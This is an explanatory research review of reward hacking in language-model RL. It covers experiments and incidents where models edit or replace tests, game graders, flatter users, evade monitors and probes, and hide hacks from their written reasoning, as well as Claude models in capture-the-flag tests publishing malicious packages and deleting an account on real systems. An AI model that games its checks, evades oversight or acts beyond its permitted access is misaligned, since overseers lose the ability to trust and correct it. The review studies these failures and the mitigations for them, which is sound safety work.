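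| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. It is also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, where a model is pressured to falsify reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87 percent rate before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. This is encouraging in one way, since the model could evidently keep its word. But its honesty depended heavily on a belief about scoring, and it might disappear if that belief changed.

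These results don't show that cheating causes reward-seeking, because the o3 run rewarded many things. To test this more closely, the researchers obtained two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three pairings that included the grader, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model took up hacking less strongly.

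The documents in this test never mentioned editing test files, and writing a comprehension is not cheating. So training that rewarded one form of cheating had made the models more responsive to other things they believed a grader would reward. This responsiveness is a trait, though both the training and the tests involved programming.

The evidence about growth during training comes from a single RL run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If a new model had no grader gap, it would be hard to tell whether it was not reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

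### Cheating after character training

Besides RL on coding tasks, developers usually train a model to have a good character before releasing it, often by teaching it a constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. If cheating spreads by changing a model's character, it might spread less in a model whose character is firmly established. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

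*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures hacking with tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The tasks are adapted from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software. In some tasks, the researchers changed the expected result of one test. If a function should return 4, for example, the test might require 5. In others, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A model that follows the written specification must fail, so any pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

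The leading models of 2025 cheated often on the harder tasks. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered result, but only 2.9 percent of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent of the time under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any faulty test. The loosest instructions asked the model to pass all the tests, which partly excuses the cheating, but the rate stayed above 85 percent when Zhong and colleagues removed that request.

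Khursheed and colleagues wrote constitutions with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to prefer America. gpt-oss-20b did not have these preferences before, so they made it easy to check that the training had worked. The researchers taught the constitutions with synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and RL, and the models adopted the preferences. They then trained the original model and two of the character-trained ones for 50 steps of RL on hackable coding tasks.

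The original model's hack rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent, even under the strict instructions. The character-trained models also learned to hack, reaching 52 percent with one constitution and 13 percent with the other. That difference is weak evidence about the constitutions, because repeat runs also varied widely. When the researchers trained the same two models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent. The hackable tasks therefore probably caused most of the cheating, at least with the first constitution.

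Character training had a more lasting effect outside programming. On the prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, most of which ask for ordinary text, the character-trained models gamed the stated metric about half as often as the original model, even after RL had taught all of them to hack code. The researchers also mixed questions about the constitution, which includes a rule against gaming evaluations, into the RL and rewarded answers that followed it. Compared with mixing in ordinary chat, this lowered the hack rate on the text prompts from 37 percent to about 25 percent but did not reduce cheating on the impossible coding tasks.

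The models showed little sign of getting worse in general. On open questions meant to reveal emergent misalignment, at most 0.5 percent of answers were seriously misaligned after any of the training. Harmful actions in simulated workplaces became slightly more common. With one constitution, the rate of lying in a standard honesty test rose from 18.6 to 29.4 percent after RL on hackable tasks. Most of that increase could have come from coding RL in general, because ordinary bug-fixing RL raised the same model's rate to 25.2 percent. With the other constitution, the rate was higher after ordinary RL than after RL on hackable tasks.

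The experiment used one small model, ran training only once per constitution, and made every coding task in the hackable RL exploitable. Real training mixes hackable tasks with sound ones. A larger model might adhere to its constitution more firmly or find more ways around it.

### A general trait or a habit tied to grading

The best evidence for the strong reading comes from Taylor and colleagues' GPT-4.1 and Jose and Stastny's Llama, which misbehaved in situations unrelated to any score. But supervised fine-tuning or hints about the exploits may have encouraged these models to adopt the persona of a cheater. When models found exploits with less help, they mostly cheated only on tasks similar to those where cheating had been rewarded. Anthropic's model is the most important evidence for a position between the two readings, because it would do serious harm, but apparently only for a score.

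Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular range of inputs, "not as a global binary trait". A model might think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on its sense of what users like. Some researchers discussing the negative result suggest that models differ in how consistent their character is across settings. A more consistent model should be harder to corrupt in unusual situations, but if it does learn to cheat in one setting, more of its other behavior should change. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

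A habit tied to grading can still cause a lot of harm, because much of the work people give models looks graded. Software has tests, agents get goals with clear success criteria, and companies monitor their models' output. The harm depends on how a model decides that something is scoring it. In one example from an o3 checkpoint, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, following the text instead of the user even though no real grader was present.

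The conclusion that rewarded cheating stays narrow also depends on which situations researchers have tested. A model that behaves well in their tests without a visible grader might still cheat in an untested setting. Conversely, a single bad result is weak evidence of a general trait when one scenario, such as framing a colleague, accounts for most of the measured misalignment.

### Why ordinary audits would miss it

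A typical alignment audit puts a model in a range of situations and looks for bad behavior. If the model misbehaves only for a score, it will look safe in situations without one. The Anthropic researchers said that Hacker-Opus's misalignment was very hard to detect with normal behavioral evaluations, although the model had taken part in unauthorized attacks in all of their simulated versions of the recent incidents.

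In a deliberately extreme case, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests only when the user claimed to be one of its graders. After training, it gave harmful answers to 96 percent of new requests that opened with this claim and to fewer than 1 percent of the same requests without it. An auditor who didn't know about the claim would have seen a model that almost always refused. The training directly rewarded this difference, which ordinary RL need not do, but the result shows how completely a model can separate the two settings.

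Adding a visible score to an audit helps only if the model doesn't recognize the audit as a test of its honesty, because a reward-seeking model that suspects such a test has a reason to behave well. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well in an audit under those conditions. When a test openly set a grader's preferred coding style against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and followed the user's preference. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the prompt partly to avoid this problem.

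Reading the model's reasoning catches some of these cases. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a tool that reads the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model can notice a grader and still do what its user wants, so awareness alone does not show reward-seeking. To test for reward-seeking, an auditor has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes.

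## Experiments that corrected the faulty grader or limited its effects

If a model stops misbehaving when researchers remove its grader's error and change nothing else, the error was a cause of the misbehavior. Such experiments also indicate what developers can do about the problem.

### Closing the loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems from the website LeetCode, using a grader with one loophole. The grader checks a program by calling a function named "run_tests", and the prompt mentions that name. If the model's program defines its own "run_tests", that function replaces the real tests. Passing earns a reward of 3, and code that compiles earns another 0.5. An honest solution earns as much as a hack, and the prompt doesn't encourage cheating.

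The researchers published the first version of this benchmark in late 2025. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 200 steps of RL, it cheated on about 79 percent of new problems, and on another 14 percent it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. When the researchers closed the loophole and repeated the training, the model hardly ever cheated.

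The loophole was necessary for the cheating but did not always lead to it. In the 2026 version, all ten runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, 20 percent of which the model could initially solve. Only six of ten runs learned to cheat on an easier set, where the model could initially solve 49 percent.

In a second experiment, the grader's error was less obvious. The grader scored short biographies of famous people for detail, correctness and writing quality. When all three had equal weight, training raised the share of claims that a fact-checking model could confirm from 23 to 49 percent. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on detail and kept the prompts the same, the share fell to 11 percent, because the trained model padded its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

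### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

Developers can't close a loophole they don't know about, but they can add a monitor, a second grader that looks for cheating. The 2025 benchmark compared two ways to use a monitor. The penalty method subtracts 3 points from the reward of every flagged output, while the screening method excludes flagged outputs from the update to the model. The researchers ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

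The researchers started with a perfect monitor, which used the real tests to identify every cheating program. The penalty kept cheating at about zero, and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. Both methods produced models that coded better than one trained without the loophole, a result the researchers could not explain.

They then weakened the monitor by reversing a random share of its verdicts. At 90 percent accuracy, one of the three penalty runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent. The expected rewards help explain why. If p is the share of problems that the model solves honestly, then

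cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p

Honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the model solves more than 20 percent of the problems, which is about the share it solved at the start. With a 70 percent accurate monitor, it would have to solve more than 60 percent. A penalty of 4 would remove the incentive to cheat at 90 percent accuracy, but it would also take more reward from honest programs that the monitor wrongly flags.

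The benchmark also included two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and an LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). The probe was only about 80 percent accurate during training, but using it to penalize the model prevented cheating in all three runs. When the probe was used for screening, one of three runs learned to cheat. The judge's penalty gave some protection, but two of its three screening runs learned to cheat. Both uses of the judge left the model clearly worse at coding than the perfect monitor or the probe did. At equal accuracy, screening lowered coding performance by about 2 percentage points less than a penalty did. A penalty applies to the whole program, so wrongly flagging a program also penalizes the sound code in it.

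These results looked less promising in 2026, when Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times for 400 steps. Screening with a perfect monitor failed in four of the ten runs. The monitor flagged a program only if it was incorrect and replaced the tests. Correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in the training data with full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests.

Penalties from a new probe and a new judge failed in most runs. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this specific kind of cheating, and the new one on general examples of deception. The earlier success therefore probably depended in part on researchers knowing the exploit in advance.

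### How a model games a second grader

Once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the combined reward is another imperfect proxy. A hack that the monitor misses earns full reward, so training favors the kinds of hack the monitor tends to miss. Wong and colleagues tested monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy whose errors were purely random, so a model couldn't exploit them. These monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

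With Qwen3 235B as the judge, 29 percent of hacks were followed by an explanation of the code, up from 5 percent without a judge. The share that printed labeled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, even though it was instructed not to trust explanations. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains much of the evasion.

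Adding more judges may not help, because judges the model had never trained against also became less accurate. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43 percent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 percent for three other judges. More capable judges worked better in training, although all the judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of examples. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

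The model evaded the probe in two stages. At first it produced hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Later its internal activity changed, so the probe gave the same text lower scores. The second kind of evasion is more worrying because it could also affect other tools that read a model's internal activity, though the change was mostly confined to layers near the one the probe monitored. Screening prevented the second kind but not the first.

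Light penalties did not stop the cheating, and under heavy ones, training mainly rewarded avoiding the monitor. Under the heaviest penalty, which rose with the probe's score, 40 percent of runs ended up producing useless answers, such as programs that returned their input. Google had a related problem when it accidentally penalized shortcuts that a model mentioned in its written reasoning.

Better-designed monitoring can still be useful. Wong and colleagues made their monitors more sensitive, added easier problems, and used a stronger judge or combined the probe with screening. They tested these changes on medical questions, with a grader that gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved monitors cut this sycophancy by about 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy.

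For the biographies, the best judge eliminated the extreme padding, but only 32 percent of claims were confirmed, compared with 49 percent when the researchers corrected the weights. Correcting the grader therefore worked better than monitoring its effects, at least where the researchers knew what to correct.

### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompts to ask the model for the hack or to describe it as acceptable, then remove that text before release. The model can then learn to hack when asked without learning to hack by default. The text has to stay in the training prompts, because GPT-4o-mini cheated more after researchers deleted it from otherwise honest examples.

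This method clearly worked for Khalifa and colleagues. They added a hint about the loophole to their arithmetic prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every training problem. Without the hint, both models almost stopped cheating.

Results on the LeetCode benchmark were less consistent. Some models rarely cheated once the request was removed, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding ability the most.

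Inoculation may be more useful for preventing cheating from leading to wider misalignment. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran the Anthropic experiment that Golechha and colleagues later tried to reproduce. According to a summary, *Three Effective Mitigations for Reward Hacking* (2026), three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting removed the wider misalignment even though the model still learned to hack. This fits Jose and Stastny's finding that the effects of cheating depend partly on what a model associates with it.

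MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding environments from Anthropic's production training. However, they first told the model about hacking strategies, through synthetic documents or the prompt, so their experiment doesn't show how inoculation affects exploits that a model discovers by itself.

### Confining the hack to removable parameters

GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, uses a monitor without letting it change the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead use its verdicts to decide which of the model's parameters to update. The method has five steps:

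1. Freeze the original model and add two equally sized sets of new neurons to every layer. One set, called "retain", is for wanted behavior and the other, "forget", is for hacks.
2. Have the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on, and score the attempts with the ordinary faulty grader.
3. Let the monitor sort the attempts. Unflagged attempts update both sets. Flagged ones update only the forget set, at double strength, so that hacks are reinforced as much overall as they would be without the monitor.
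4. Alongside this, train the retain set alone on "anchor" tasks, preferably ones without loopholes, so that it works without the forget set.
5. After training, delete the forget set.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages by leaving detected hacks out of the group average. These hacks tend to score well, so including them would give most of the other attempts negative advantages.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game with Qwen3-8B, which they had first fine-tuned on the data that contained about 1.2 percent hacks. Their monitor caught only programs that replaced the test with one that always passed, and missed those that removed a rule from the test or changed the problem. A penalty based on this monitor eliminated the detectable hack, but the model then removed a rule in about 26 percent of its attempts, which the monitor did not detect.

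With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. Deleting the forget set reduced the rate of all hacks to 1.6 percent, below the 4.7 percent rate before RL. On a version of the game without loopholes, this model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. When the researchers kept both sets of neurons but let every attempt update both, the final model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

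This experiment doesn't show that GRAFT can remove undetected hacks that a model has learned, because those hacks never became common during training. The model could earn full reward with the detectable hack, so it gained nothing by trying others. The penalty, by contrast, had removed that option and made the undetected hacks worthwhile.

Six simpler tasks are a better test because models did produce undetected hacks during training in some of them. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as the color of a banana and received extra reward for words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but missed "indeed". Across the six tasks, models trained with flagged answers penalized or dropped still hacked, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT greatly reduced both the kind of hack the monitor could detect and the kind it missed, often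 even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable ones. In these tests, GRAFT also used a penalty for flagged answers when training the retain set.

Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations besides the lack of incentive. The forget set may learn a general tendency to hack, so that the combined model is already likely to produce undetected hacks and they cause only small updates. Or these updates may mostly strengthen features the forget set already has. The evidence for both is limited, though there is some sign of a general tendency. On LeetCode problems in a similar format, the model with both sets switched on cheated about 40 percent of the time, mainly by hard-coding expected answers, which it could not have learned in the arithmetic game. Deleting the forget set reduced this to 10 percent, close to the original 11.5 percent. But the cheating did not carry over to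 four of five other formats.

GRAFT can also be used in supervised fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents at work, half of which contained hacks, but labeled only a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the GRAFT model did not hack on any of 99 new tasks. The model without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on perfectly filtered data both hacked about 30 percent of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had hack rates below about 5 percent, so GRAFT's advantage was unclear. The researchers note that ignoring a user's request to look for hacks is not always desirable. They trained only one model with each method.

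GRAFT has several limitations:

- It fails if what the forget set learns from detected hacks doesn't extend to undetected ones. In one of the simple tasks, swapping which words the monitor could detect produced a model that hacked about 60 percent of the time.
- The final model often did worse on the intended task than one trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the forget set. If a model hacks on every attempt, it has no honest successes to learn from.
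- The RL experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks completed in a single response, and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, so they could not estimate how often this happens in practice.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another method, which doesn't use monitors. It adds a training term that keeps the model's word-by-word predictions on the prompt close to the original model's, while leaving its responses free to change. On three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training.

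### Stricter tests, solving first and human checks

The most direct fix is a stricter test suite. Suppose a wrong program has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass a suite of three tests 51 percent of the time, but a suite of thirty only about 0.1 percent of the time. But adding tests won't help if the program replaces them. On the LeetCode tasks, a developer could prevent this by defining the real test function after loading the model's program, so that the program couldn't overwrite it. The program might still interfere in another way, such as by changing how Python compares values.

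When no test can check an answer, a judge can solve the problem itself before seeing the model's answer. This removed most of the false approvals in Zhou's self-play experiment, but the experiment used small models and school mathematics. The judge must be able to solve the problem, so the method is probably weakest on hard tasks.

Having people check a sample of grades can reveal errors that automated graders share. Wong and colleagues compared their medical grader with human judgments on 50 answers and found 96 percent agreement, with a confidence interval of about 87 to 99 percent. Such a check is reliable only for the kind of output sampled. Training changes the outputs, so developers would have to repeat the check during training, concentrating on outputs that the grader accepts.

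The chance of finding at least one hack in a random sample of n outputs is

1 − (1 − share of outputs that are hacks)^n

Hacks made up 1.2 percent of Khalifa and colleagues' filtered data. If reviewers recognized every hack they saw, they would find at least one about 70 percent of the time by checking 100 examples, and about 95 percent of the time by checking 250. Checking a small sample can therefore reveal a problem large enough to matter, but it can't remove the remaining hacks.

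### Which questions the repairs address

The repairs act at different points between a grader's error and a trait in a released model. For each repair, the table shows which of the five questions it addresses and which evidence described here comes closest to production training.

| Repair | Question it addresses | Evidence closest to production |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests | Does the grader accept bad outputs? | Closed loophole, Qwen3-4B |
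| Judge that solves first | Does the grader accept bad outputs? | Small models, school mathematics |
| Human checks of a sample | Does the grader accept bad outputs, and how often? | 50 medical answers |
| Penalty or screening | Does training amplify them? | Qwen3-4B, with mixed results |
| Inoculation prompting | Does the result spread beyond the task? | Anthropic's production coding environments |
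| GRAFT | Does it survive to release? | Qwen3-8B in RL, Qwen3-32B in fine-tuning |

Inoculation prompting has the strongest evidence from realistic training, but in that experiment researchers told the model about hacking in advance. Most of the other tests used Qwen models, which learned to hack less readily than GPT-OSS in EleutherAI's experiments, so the fixes they tested may be too weak for a model that learns to hack more easily.

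## Cases in which developers traced unwanted habits to a reward signal

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew before training which grader was faulty. A developer with a released model usually notices a strange habit first and then has to find its cause in a training process with several stages and many reward signals.

### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case. Around the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52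 percent more common. This did not seem alarming at the time. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, so OpenAI had no sign that a particular change in training was responsible.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. One of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that called for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it:

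(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt alone could have caused some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs from the same task. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them.

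Comparing outputs to the same problem rules out the possibility that some subjects lead to both mentions of goblins and high scores. The signal may still have favored a whimsical style in which goblins were common, but training makes the words more likely either way. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, so it doesn't indicate how large the advantage was.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it. When the company tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same factor in each. For example, if goblins had gone from 3 to 9 percent of outputs with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of outputs without it. The creature words therefore count as a trait, since they spread to outputs that the reward did not cover.

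Reusing the model's outputs probably made the habit worse. Some outputs from RL later serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate tics that RL rewarded. A filter that looks for mistakes would not reject a correct answer for mentioning a goblin. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

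OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the words.

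The case would be stronger if OpenAI had trained an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward. It is also unclear how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused outputs, because the reward itself may still have been in use when that model's training began.

### Why a habit learned under one prompt appears under others

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four habits: mentioning goblins, keeping their reasoning short, flattering the user, and reward hacking. For each habit they trained 15 copies of each model, each with a different system prompt, for a total of 120 models. They then measured how closely the habit stayed tied to its prompt:

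narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

The average leaves out any prompt that asks for the habit.

The researchers hypothesized that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona also influences what it does under other prompts. Training under a prompt close to the default would change the shared persona and so spread the habit, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character would mostly change that character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured closeness by running each model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing its average internal activity with the average under the default prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

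Under a playful prompt, the goblin habit mostly stayed where the researchers had taught it, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This result can be consistent with what OpenAI saw because the two used different measures, and equal relative growth is compatible with a large gap in percentage points. In the example above, the goblin rate triples under both conditions while the gap between the conditions widens from 2.9 to 8.7 points.

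Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues taught some models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them on a second habit under other prompts. When the second habit was sycophancy, its narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 in models without the first stage. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points, though this is less surprising because the habit was already present everywhere. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit rewarded late may spread further than it would in a fresh model. Goblins in general fine-tuning data could have had this effect at OpenAI, but that is a guess.

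The researchers also found that they could confine a habit by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the model's answers under the default prompt. The table shows how often each habit appeared after training under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and habit | Training prompt | Other prompts | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
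| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

In RL, a similar penalty almost entirely prevented the habit from forming. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode tasks in which a program can replace its own tests. After ordinary RL, the model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that prohibited cheating made no difference. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2 percent under any of the four prompts. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged the exploit before the model could discover it and be rewarded for it. Inoculation prompting was much less effective here, and the model still cheated in 23 to 45 percent of answers.

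A standard KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also eliminated the cheating, but the model learned little else. Averaged over the four prompts, it solved about 40 percent of the problems, roughly the same as before training, while the model trained with the new penalty solved about 44 percent. Differences of this size are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The experiments also covered only small models and habits tied to a system prompt, whereas real conversations can set a context in many other ways.

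### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding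 sycophancy in check. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays as good as it was. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, then

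- with 90 percent of the weight on the main signal, the candid answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63
- with 60 percent of the weight on the main signal, the candid answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72

Training favors the candid answer as long as the main signal has more than about 71 percent of the weight. If the main signal starts at 90 percent, a change that takes away 10 points leaves it at 80 percent and would look safe when tested alone. Three such changes together bring it down to 60 percent, and training starts to favor flattery.

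None of OpenAI's checks stopped the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but the launch process did not include one for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

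The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. OpenAI evaluates such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the reward signal and the test. Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges had the same weakness, because outputs that fooled the judge used in training also fooled the stronger judge.

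OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let bad behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to have some volunteers try updates early. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

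The evidence that the thumbs ratings were responsible is weaker than the evidence about the Nerdy reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version with every change except the new signal. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. The explanation is still plausible, since reward models trained on people's preferences are known to overrate agreement with the user. By the definitions used here, the result was closer to a learned exploit than to a trait, because the flattery appeared in the same kind of ordinary conversations that the ratings came from.

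### Google's training pressure on written reasoning

Grading can also teach a model to hide a bad habit. If training penalizes what a model writes about taking shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes. Google found that unmentioned shortcuts became more common in a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that characteristics of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the course of training, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for such terms would have wrongly concluded that it was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning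 rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of hacks grew in line with those characteristics, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the drop in hacking terms came mostly from a change in how the model wrote about its hacks, such as using fewer or vaguer words.

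Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is more direct causal evidence than OpenAI published about sycophancy, where no run isolated the suspected signal. But the comparison covers only mentions of hacking, not the hacking itself. RL often makes hacking more common even without pressure on reasoning, so the pressure may not have caused the 26 percent increase.

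The run was small and, according to Google, was not part of any production model. Google analyzed it afterwards to estimate what training on a model's reasoning does. Cheng points out that the released model Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning. That ability could have many causes and isn't evidence that Google put the same pressure on that model's reasoning.

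This result is troubling even in a small run, because developers depend on written reasoning to discover other problems. For instance, much of the evidence about reward-seeking comes from models that wrote openly about their graders. Training that makes a model stop mentioning its hacks leaves the hacks in place and makes them harder to find.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

The causes of Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents are much less certain. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's systems. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

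In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried many ways to register an account, then published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

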